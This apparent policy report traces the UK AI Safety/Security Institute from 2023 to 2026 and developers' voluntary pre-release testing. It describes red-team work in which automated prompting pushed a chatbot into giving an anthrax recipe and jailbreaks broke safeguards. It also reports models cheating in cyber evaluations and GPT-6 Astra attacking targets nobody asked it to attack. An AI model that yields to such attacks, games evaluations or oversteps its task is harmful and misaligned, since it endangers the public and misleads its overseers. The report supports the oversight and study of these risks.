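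Ministers promised a permanent Institute, but its funding was conditional. It would receive an amount equal to the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for the money. Ministers also promised it priority use of the public AI computers, including Isambard-AI. The founding paper did not make the Institute a legal entity separate from its department, so a later government could rename, move or close it without asking Parliament to change the law.

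### From a global hub to a network

British officials wanted other countries to use the new body. In the launch release they called it a "new global hub" that would test emerging types of AI. In the founding paper, ministers described a global hub for safety *research* and offered to share results with other countries where it was safe to do so, a smaller ambition than testing models on behalf of the world. The United States, Singapore, Germany, Canada and Japan endorsed the Institute, according to techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, but their endorsement did not oblige them to rely on it.

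The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, the summit's first day, in a speech by Harris at the American embassy in London. The institute would belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. CSIS thought the two institutes complemented each other. The American one would turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into tests and technical advice for federal rules, while the British one would do research at the frontier and share it internationally.

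The American announcement was, however, a serious setback for the idea of a hub. Most of the leading developers were American companies, and their own government was now building a body that could examine their models. The British government could still hope to do the best work, but it could no longer expect to be the one place where companies brought new models and other governments got the results.

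The Institute helped to build a network of similar bodies in other countries. In April 2024, Donelan signed an agreement with the United States for their institutes to work together on testing, standards and research, and she announced a partnership with Canada the following month. Hogarth wrote that May that a network could share out the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with many governments. The Institute also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to test.

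According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), ten other countries had set up similar organisations by November 2026, often with British help. Several of these organisations, including the American one, were running tests with Inspect, which the British Institute's staff had written. This gave the Institute some of the influence that officials had wanted for a hub. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the Institute could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because it belonged to neither of the AI superpowers.

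The same article shows how limited that independence was. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days. A hub that depends on companies in another country can lose its purpose if that country's government objects, and a formal agreement between two institutes does little to prevent this.

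The British government has nevertheless returned to the idea. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release from about 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the Institute's expertise. He also said that it would publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. This time the government was offering help with tests and standards that other countries could apply themselves.

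### The State of the Science report

The "State of the Science" report, as officials called it, was a more direct successor to the risk papers than the Institute was. At Bletchley, countries agreed to support this "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

British ministers later wrote in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the risk papers by the department and the Government Office for Science had "laid the groundwork for an international agreement" on evaluating the science of AI safety. The dates do not support this if "groundwork" means that other governments read the papers and then saw the need for a joint report, because British officials had already proposed the report alongside the October draft (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). The claim is more plausible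 if it means that officials learned from writing the papers what an international version would need. By mid-October they had nearly finished a survey of the evidence, and would have known on how many of its questions experts disagreed.

In the original proposal, participating countries would have nominated the report's authors. In the founding paper, ministers instead described a group of leading academics under Bengio, with a separate advisory panel of representatives from the countries at the summit. Governments could comment through the panel, and scientists would do the writing. The Institute would provide the secretariat, meaning the staff who organise the work.

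The new report's authorship was more transparent than the main risk paper's, because it had a named chair and a panel representing many governments. Like the British paper, it would summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, and would make no policy recommendations.

The panel first met early in 2024, with 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations taking part. An interim version of the report came out in May, a week before the Seoul summit. Hogarth compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments, and said that it recorded disagreements among scientists as well as the risks of general-purpose AI. The report had already been renamed the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The first full edition, titled the International AI Safety Report, was announced on 29 January 2025, before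 the Paris summit, according to a copy of the government's news listing on Longterm Wiki.

The international report could not easily replace all three risk papers. Annex B had used British intelligence assessments, which no government would readily share with a panel open to every country at Bletchley, including China. The international report was also a review of published research, which is not well suited to the 18-month security forecasts in Annex B. The Institute kept that side of the work. Its advisers included security officials, and ministers had written in its founding paper that it would use the expertise of the defence and intelligence agencies.

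The Institute's staff organised the writing of the report, and ministers also expected the Institute's own research to inform it. An institute can do both jobs honestly, but the drawback is that readers have to trust the authors to treat its findings like anyone else's. The international panel gives readers some reason for that trust, and more than they had with a paper that British officials wrote alone.

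### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, set out the change in Munich. He called it the "logical next step" in the government's approach to responsible AI development (SecurityInformed, 2025) and said it would help to grow the economy.

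The department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gave the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would work with the government's defence laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. UKAuthority also reported controversy over signs that the government was paying less attention to safety. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign a new international agreement on AI.

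Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. He was partly right, because ministers had put both safety and security within the Institute's scope in 2023, and by February 2024 Hogarth had already limited its misuse tests to weapons and cyber attacks. The criminal misuse team also has a clear precedent in the risk papers, since Annex B ranked digital crime as the top threat.

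The founding paper had given societal impacts and loss of control the same standing as misuse, but the department's examples in 2025 included neither. Changing the emphasis was easy because no law defined what the Institute had to study.

The AI Security Institute's mission had changed again by November 2026. On its government web page, it says it exists to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and that it does research and develops and tests measures to reduce those risks. Sunak's government had asked it mainly to find out what models could do, but by 2026 its staff also worked on making them safer. At the same time, loss of control returned to the centre of policy when Burnham named human control over AI as the principle he wanted countries to unite around.

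### The Institute in late 2026

The Institute no longer belongs to the science department, which created it. On 22 July 2026, Burnham's government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would divide the department's functions among other departments and move the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The Institute for Government criticised the break-up, saying the old department "made sense". The new arrangement somewhat resembles that of 2023, when Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the science secretary.

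The government also created a new AI Taskforce under the prime minister to direct AI strategy and find opportunities for growth and better public services. This is close to the first Taskforce's original purpose.

The Institute is much larger than the team Hogarth described. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government backing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, puts the amount the government provided in 2025 at £240 million and the annual budget at about £66 million. The £240 million and the Taskforce's first £100 million together come close to the £360 million total. Both sources put the budget of the equivalent American body at about $10 million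 a year.

In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor, John Healey, included the money in that month's Budget. The sum equals nearly two years of the budget that Mint reported, though the Treasury did not say how many years it would cover. Concern about AI had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In 2023 ministers had made later funding depend on a continuing need, and by this measure the Institute had met their condition.

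The Institute's legal position has changed much less than its budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that it still had no power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change this. The same month, a committee of MPs recommended such legislation. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and any power to stop an unsafe release.

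The MPs proposed giving these powers to a separate regulator rather than to the Institute. The regulator could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training runs and delay or prohibit the release of a model. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This plan would keep ministers' 2023 distinction between testing and regulating, but add the enforcement they had left out. The Institute's scientists could continue to work with companies without also having to punish them.

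By then the Institute was providing the government's evidence on AI risk, as the risk papers had in 2023. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter to Burnham, and his office published it the next day at his request. He had drawn on conversations with the Institute and the heads of AI companies when he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. As in October 2023, the public received the government's evidence at about the same time as the prime minister's response to it. In 2026, though, Burnham said that the Institute had briefed him, and Downing Street linked the letter to his warning. No comparable document is known from the weeks when Sunak decided to create the Institute.

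## How developers came to accept testing before release

The Institute had no power to demand access to models, so it could test them only with the developers' agreement. On 12 June, before the Taskforce had a chair, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He hoped this would help officials build better evaluations and understand the models' opportunities and risks.

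Sunak did not say which models the promise covered, when officials would see them or what they would be able to do with them. "Early" access would let officials examine a model before the public could use it, but the wording also allowed "priority" access, which might only put them ahead of other customers for a product already on sale. He presented the promise as part of a research programme and did not suggest that officials would check a model before its developer could release it. A week later, the technology news site TNW noted in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

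If TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting in May is right, the three companies privately accepted the principle of pre-deployment testing five months before the government published the risk papers, and Sunak described what they had agreed more vaguely in public.

### The White House commitments

In July, seven companies made more detailed promises to the American government. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

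The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to red-team every major new model, using their own staff and independent specialists. They would pay particular attention to five subjects:

- help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- what happens when a model can use tools or control physical systems
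- whether a model can copy itself
- social harms such as bias and discrimination

The main risk paper covered much of the same ground three months later, so its list of dangers would have been familiar to these developers. The White House specified in its fact sheet that testing would take place before release and that independent experts would do some of it. The fact sheet appears in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

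The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of attacks by testers. They agreed to work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous abilities, and to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, accessible only to people whose jobs required them.

These promises applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. The companies would choose their own outside experts, and they did not promise to let any government test their models. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep to them until such rules took effect.

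The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group of companies on 12 September. One was the British company Stability AI, whose head of public policy, Ben Brooks, had shared the news a few hours earlier with a House of Lords committee, where he was sitting alongside Hogarth. Fifteen companies had therefore accepted outside testing six weeks before the British papers came out. Britain was asking for government staff to do some of the testing, which the Americans had not obtained.

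### The argument over access

Hogarth described the June promise in stronger terms than Sunak had. In the first progress report, which the UK Government published on 7 September, he wrote that the three companies "have already committed to giving us deep model access". He attributed the commitment to Sunak's announcement, but Sunak had not used the word "deep".

Hogarth wanted more access than the public had because his researchers planned to fine-tune models and do interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers usually need the weights, or software that lets them observe the model's internal calculations while it runs, because they can't study these by typing questions into a chatbot.

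He explained the case for government testing to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that OpenAI had made a "really earnest effort" to assess GPT-4 before releasing it and had summarised its tests in a public document called a system card. He said DeepMind had done similar work for AlphaFold. Even so, he thought self-assessment was untenable for such a consequential technology. At that point he had ten people with real expertise in frontier AI.

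Brooks expected testing to become compulsory for the most powerful models. He told the peers that developers of these models would "have to go through that evaluation process" before they could perhaps release them. He represented a company that championed smaller, openly available models, so such a rule would probably have applied mainly to its larger competitors.

By the end of September, the government and the developers disagreed about what the June promise meant. The Financial Times reported that officials wanted to examine the internal workings of the companies' models. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), a summary of that report from 29 September, said the developers were reluctant because giving access might reveal proprietary information or make them targets for cyber attacks. It added that no law required them to share anything.

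Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, which drew on the same report, reports that the companies and the government had never settled the extent or technical details of the access. They had discussed handing over model weights, but an Anthropic spokesperson said this would have "significant security implications". Anthropic was instead considering access through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send questions to a model while it stays on the developer's computers.

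Anthropic's objection had some merit. Every computer that holds a model's weights is another place they could be stolen from, and officials warned of such theft in the main risk paper a month later. But an API limits what testers can learn, because it shows them the model's answers and usually little of how it produced them. It may also let the company see the testers' questions, which is awkward when those questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

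A person close to the talks denied that the companies were obstructing them, telling the Financial Times, "There is no button these companies can just press to make it happen," and calling these "open and unresolved research questions". Hogarth also seems to have treated the problem as partly technical. In the second progress report, he announced a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for managing outside access to data and models, to help build infrastructure for safety research across governments and AI organisations.

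Sunak and Hogarth described the companies' promise differently from month to month.

| Date in 2023 | Who | How they described the access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Sunak | "early or priority access" |
| 7 September | Hogarth | "deep model access", to which the companies had "already committed" |
| 26 October | Sunak | "privileged access", with which the companies had "already trusted the UK" |
| 30 October | Hogarth | "early and deeper access", which his team had been working "to secure" |
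| 2 November | Sunak | "privileged access", which the companies had agreed to "deepen" |

The entries for 26 and 30 October are hard to reconcile. Sunak said in his speech that the UK already had this access and nobody else did. Four days later, Hogarth wrote in the report published by the UK Government that his team had been working with the companies since June to obtain it. Both could be true if the companies had given officials access to some of their models and were still negotiating over the rest. Neither man named a model that the Taskforce had examined before release.

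Hogarth's account is more reliable than Sunak's. Hogarth's team would use the access, so he was better placed to know what was missing, and he gained nothing by admitting that it was incomplete. Sunak was presenting the access as a reason to put the Institute in Britain.

### What the participants agreed on 2 November

The UK Government published the testing statement on the summit's last day. It lists leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The industry leaders came from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so these ten names represent nine companies, the number Hogarth later gave.

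China and 17 other countries that had agreed the Declaration the day before are not listed in the testing agreement. In his closing speech, Sunak attributed the agreement to "like-minded governments" and companies. Some reporters confused the two groups. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* credited 27 governments with the testing deal. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the deal as signed by governments, although it was a chair's statement, which has no signatures.

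The participants used cautious language. They "recognised" the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, "noted" that good evaluation was technically difficult, and "acknowledged" a list of principles. The governments said they "plan" to invest in their own ability to test models, "depending on their circumstances", and "will plan to" collaborate, which is a weaker commitment than promising to collaborate. They also planned to exchange staff, develop shared methods and agree common standards "in due course".

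The main principle about governments was narrower than the headlines suggested. Governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models "developed within their countries". A government could fulfil that role by ensuring that someone else ran the tests. Under this principle, the British government was responsible for models Google DeepMind built in London, and the French government for Mistral's. But most of the nine companies were American, and the principle gave Britain no claim to examine a model that OpenAI had built in San Francisco.

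Two other passages help Britain's case. In one, governments of countries where a model is on sale keep their responsibility to protect their own citizens. In the other, governments plan to share test results with those countries when they can do so safely. The British government also said the Institute's first milestone would be to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. The Institute would need the companies' cooperation for this, because the other governments had not agreed to provide their companies' models.

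Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running safety tests, for transparency, and for the technical means of reducing risks. All the large developers were already doing some of this. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* claimed that the agreement marked a move away from leaving the safety of models solely to the companies. That fairly describes the governments' new role, but the companies kept their existing role.

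The testing statement does not use the word "access" or specify what officials would be able to see, despite five months of argument over that question. It also does not specify how long testers would have with a model before its release, or require anyone to publish results, delay a release or fix a fault that testers find. Axios pointed out that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the Institute, as described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This did not break any rule in the statement.

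The agreement was voluntary, although UKTN (2023) reported at the time that this was unclear. Sunak defended the voluntary approach. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he thought that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary eventually but that governments could act faster without new laws. But Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK government's own press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

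### One sentence in two documents

Hogarth's second progress report contains the closest match between the Taskforce's work and anything the summit produced.

| Second progress report, 30 October | Testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|
| It is critical that the "potential risks of new models are rigorously and independently assessed", both before and after deployment, for "harmful capabilities" | It is critical that the "potential risks of new models are rigorously assessed", both before and after deployment |

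In both documents the sentence begins by calling it "critical" that frontier AI is "developed safely". The testing statement also includes Hogarth's idea, but in a different position, as a closing clause about "evaluating for potentially harmful capabilities". Two writers would not produce all of this independently, so either one document borrowed from the other or both borrowed from a third.

This shows that either the testing statement drew on the Taskforce's language or Hogarth's report drew on the statement's. Hogarth's report came out three days earlier, but a statement covering ten countries, the European Union and nine companies must have been in preparation before 30 October. He may have copied the sentence from a draft that British officials were already showing to other governments. The Taskforce and the summit team belonged to the same department, and Hogarth wrote in the report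 that they had between them dealt with more than 30 countries at a senior level, so sharing text would have been routine.

Bloomberg reported on the October draft of the Declaration, so it can be compared with the final text to see which words changed. This cannot be done for the testing statement because no draft of it has come to light.

Because the sentence omits the word "independently", a developer could satisfy it by testing its own model thoroughly. Elsewhere in the testing statement, the participants used a weaker word, "external", for the evaluations that governments should see to. A consultancy that a developer picks and pays is external, but few people would call it independent.

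Somebody may have objected to "independently" during the negotiations, as somebody seems to have objected to "dangerous" in the Declaration. The British government did write in its overall summary of the summit, which other governments did not have to approve, that companies had agreed to support independent testing. But it is just as possible that the original sentence never contained the word and Hogarth added it when he borrowed the sentence. He had been arguing against self-assessment since September, and he could word his own report as strongly as he liked.

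If a company objected, it was probably not Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the UK government's press release that the Institute could play an important role in promoting "independent evaluations across the spectrum of risks". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed "robust safety tests and evaluations" in the same release without saying who should run them.

### Whether the government's evidence came up

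Hogarth later wrote that the demonstrations and the published risk paper had led to the companies' agreement. If so, the summit records might contain some trace of the demonstrations and the paper.

Delegates held eight roundtables on the first day, and testing came up in most of the short summaries the UK government published. The group on misuse said governments needed to work with industry and experts, "especially on testing". The group on unpredictable advances said the promise of benefits did not justify rushing or skipping tests. The group on loss of control wanted developers to test models rigorously in secure environments. Donelan's group, on what developers should do, concluded that company policies did not replace government standards and regulation, and that trusted outside bodies such as the new British and American institutes would have to supply standard benchmarks.

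None of the summaries mentions the risk papers or the Taskforce's demonstrations, and neither do the summaries of the second day's three roundtables, which the UK government published on 3 November. The testing statement refers to the Declaration twice but does not mention the risk papers.

This is weak evidence against Hogarth's claim. Each summary is only a handful of bullet points, and a delegate alarmed by a demonstration in the morning might have argued for testing in the afternoon without mentioning the demonstration. The summaries also do not cover the separate session in which the leaders negotiated the testing statement.

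One sign that the papers' contents reached the discussion is that the group on loss of control reported "currently insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. GO-Science had reached the same judgement in Annex A, in much the same words. A delegate may have read the annex, but British officials produced the summaries in consultation with each chair, so a note-taker could have supplied the phrase. In either case, the phrase concerns how serious the risk was, not a company's decision to open its models to testers.

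### What was new in November

| | June promise to the UK | White House commitments | Testing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3 | 7 in July, 15 by September | 9 |
| Governments | UK | US | 10 countries and the EU |
| Models covered | Not specified | More powerful than any already released | "Next generation" |
| Who tests | UK researchers | Companies and experts they choose | Companies and external evaluators |
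| Testing before release | Possible, through "early" access | Yes | Yes, and afterwards |
| Government access | "Early or priority" | None | Not mentioned |
| Published results | Not mentioned | Reports on significant new models | Not mentioned |

Two points in the right-hand column were new. Several governments jointly accepted that they had a role in testing private companies' models, and the participants agreed that testing should continue after release. The second point fits the main risk paper's evidence that testers miss abilities before release. It also fits the ordinary experience that every company present had with GPT-4.

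Six companies joined the original three: Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. The first four had already agreed to outside testing in July, as part of commitments that seven companies made to the White House. Mistral and xAI were not among those seven. British evidence may have influenced any of the six, but the July commitments are a simpler explanation for the first four.

The testing statement was in some ways less demanding than the earlier promises. Developers had told the White House they would publish their test results, but they did not repeat this at Bletchley. They had offered the UK access in June, and the only sign of a better offer in November was Sunak's remark in his closing speech that they had agreed to deepen it. Reports of that remark differ on which companies were involved. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* included Inflection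 among the companies that would "deepen access", and UKTN included xAI among those that had already granted it, but neither company was part of the June promise.

The developers therefore gave way on the principle of outside testing in early summer, when the Taskforce had one frontier researcher and the risk papers did not yet exist. Afterwards they resisted giving officials deeper access, and there is no public sign that the papers or the demonstrations changed their minds. Between June and November, the British government mainly gained more participants and an organisation to do the testing.

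The companies may also have been thinking about the next election. UKTN reported that on the day Sunak closed the summit, the Labour Party promised that if it won power, it would legally require developers to submit new models for independent safety tests before release. A developer that expected a Labour government had a reason to show that voluntary testing could work. This motive is a guess, since Hassabis and Amodei did not mention legislation when they welcomed the Institute.

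## What the voluntary testing delivered from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, three months after the summit, Hogarth wrote that the Institute was putting the Bletchley agreement into practice and had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the companies or the models. The testing statement had not specified what officials would see or when, so the companies' actions over the next three years are the best evidence of what they had agreed to.

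### The first tests and the first complaints

The chancellor announced in his spring Budget that the Institute had tested a frontier model before its release. Hogarth repeated the claim in the AI Security Institute's May 2024 report, again without naming the model. He mentioned only "a frontier model", although in February he had written of several models from several companies.

Between those two reports, Politico wrote that most of the companies were not taking part. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that had been one of the Taskforce's first partners, summarised the story in its newsletter. According to the summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the Institute before deployment, and only London-based Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model. If Politico was right,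 the unnamed model in the Budget probably came from Google DeepMind.

The companies mostly raised practical problems in reply. Anthropic's Jack Clark, who praised the Institute later that year, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in each country separately, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection was awkward for the UK government, which had wanted to be the world's testing hub.

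Hogarth did not answer the story directly. In a May report, he wrote that the Institute had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing and would share more in due course. He also announced the Institute's first published results, from tests in April on models already on sale. These tests did not depend on the companies' promise, because anyone could buy access to the models. They covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. The testers found that models could supply knowledge useful for harm in some fields but struggled in others, and that basic jailbreaks could get past the safeguards.

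The reports of missing access also worried the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to Computer Weekly, its chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. He was speaking about regulators in general, but the committee raised the Institute's difficulties in the same report.

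### Joint tests with the United States

The agreement that Donelan and Gina Raimondo signed in April 2024 partly addressed Clegg's objection. Their two institutes committed to working "interoperably", meaning with methods compatible enough for each to rely on the other's results. A company could then deal with both governments at once.

The institutes published their first joint pre-deployment tests that year, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both companies had been on Politico's list in April. The testers examined what the models could do in biology, cyber security and software development. They also attacked Sonnet's safeguards, which they could routinely bypass with publicly known jailbreaks.

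Each company gave the institutes access before release, but the institutes published their results about four weeks after release for Sonnet and two weeks after for o1. Customers had therefore been using Sonnet for nearly a month before the institutes reported that its safeguards were easy to defeat. Neither company visibly delayed or changed its release because of the tests.

### Agreements with individual developers

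In 2025 the British government signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (on 14 February, the day the government renamed the Institute), OpenAI (in July) and Google DeepMind (in December). The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI covered public services and the economy as well as security. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CEPA, lists Microsoft as a fourth company with an agreement and reports that all four had shared frontier models for evaluation before deployment. In February 2026 the Institute also announced a narrower partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, to study the security and social effects of voice AI.

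Five of the nine companies that backed the testing statement, including Meta and xAI, are missing from CEPA's list. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models the Institute was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the Institute published results where it could (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

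Parliament and the public therefore cannot check the arrangement model by model. The public does not know how many days testers usually get, which models companies have kept back, or what changes testers have asked for. An agreement also does not guarantee that the Institute will get a given model before release. In August 2025, TIME confirmed that Google DeepMind, the one company that had shared early in 2024, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without giving it to the Institute before deployment. The company told TIME that it did share the model with the Institute. By then, campaigners had organised an open letter asking Google to clarify its commitment, and the former defence secretary Des Browne was among those who signed it.

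Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported for the legal news service MLex that critics faulted the way Google DeepMind was now releasing new models. A developer can offer a model to the public in stages, under labels such as "preview" or "experimental", so what a promise to allow tests before "release" means depends on which stage counts as the release. Hersey also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testing bodies, the reverse of the position Politico had described seventeen months earlier.

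### How one test runs

Reporters from the New York Times watched a test at the Institute in May 2026, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried their account. Four testers checked whether a chatbot would explain how to make anthrax. They first asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

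When the testers find a fault like this, they tell the company. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said the company then tries to fix the problem and reports back, and that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The New York Times withheld the name of the chatbot in the anthrax test for safety reasons, so its readers cannot tell whether the public was already using it.

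The best-documented case of a test that changed a model before release is GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. According to CEPA, the Institute's testers found over a dozen weaknesses in the model, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. CEPA wrote that these weaknesses "would have allowed" people to develop biological weapons. That probably overstates the danger, since a person who gets past a safeguard still needs materials and laboratory skill, as officials had pointed out in the main risk paper. But the testing did work the way Hogarth had argued for in 2023, because government testers found faults that OpenAI had missed and OpenAI had time to fix them.

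OpenAI chose to act, but another developer could refuse access or ignore a finding. The Institute could then test the public version after release, brief ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to stop the release of a model that the Institute judged a serious chemical, biological or nuclear weapons risk. In his answer, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan cited the Procurement Act, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and laws on chemical and biological incidents, but he named no power to delay or prohibit a release.

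### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to the New York Times, the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The Institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

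The most striking result came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A model has to complete every step without human guidance, so a mistake at any step can end the attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 when the Institute tested it in May.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate closely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the apparent improvement from April to May could be luck. It matters more that Mythos Preview finished at all. In May the Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the testers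 took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Success in a simulation also does not show how a model would fare against a real company whose staff might notice the intrusion and stop it.

In July, the AI Security Institute's researchers reported in "Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations" that they had found cheating in all of their cyber evaluations. This was another reason for caution, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it did not use. The testers can correct for this only when they notice it, and they warned that the implications grow as models become more capable.

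Ministers told the House of Lords in June that the Institute had received Anthropic's Mythos and later Fable models before their release and had identified risks in advance. The Mythos Preview test did not visibly change what Anthropic did, because the company had already decided to limit access. The findings were probably most useful to people outside the company. Security experts cited them widely, and the test gave them a measure of the model's hacking ability that did not come from its developer.

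### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

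The Institute had tested a version of Astra before release, but on a different question. It wanted to know whether Astra would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The tests were simulated and focused on supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful activity, were switched off. TNW reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

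With the classifiers off, the testers could see what the model itself tends to do. Customers use Astra with the classifiers on, so the 29.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The comparison with the older model is more informative, since Astra attacked without being asked more than four times as often.

The AI Security Institute published this result on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI attributed its stronger protections to its own "Critical" rating, not to the Institute's test, so there is no public sign that the test changed the release. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. British officials had reached much the same view of testing in the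 2023 risk papers.

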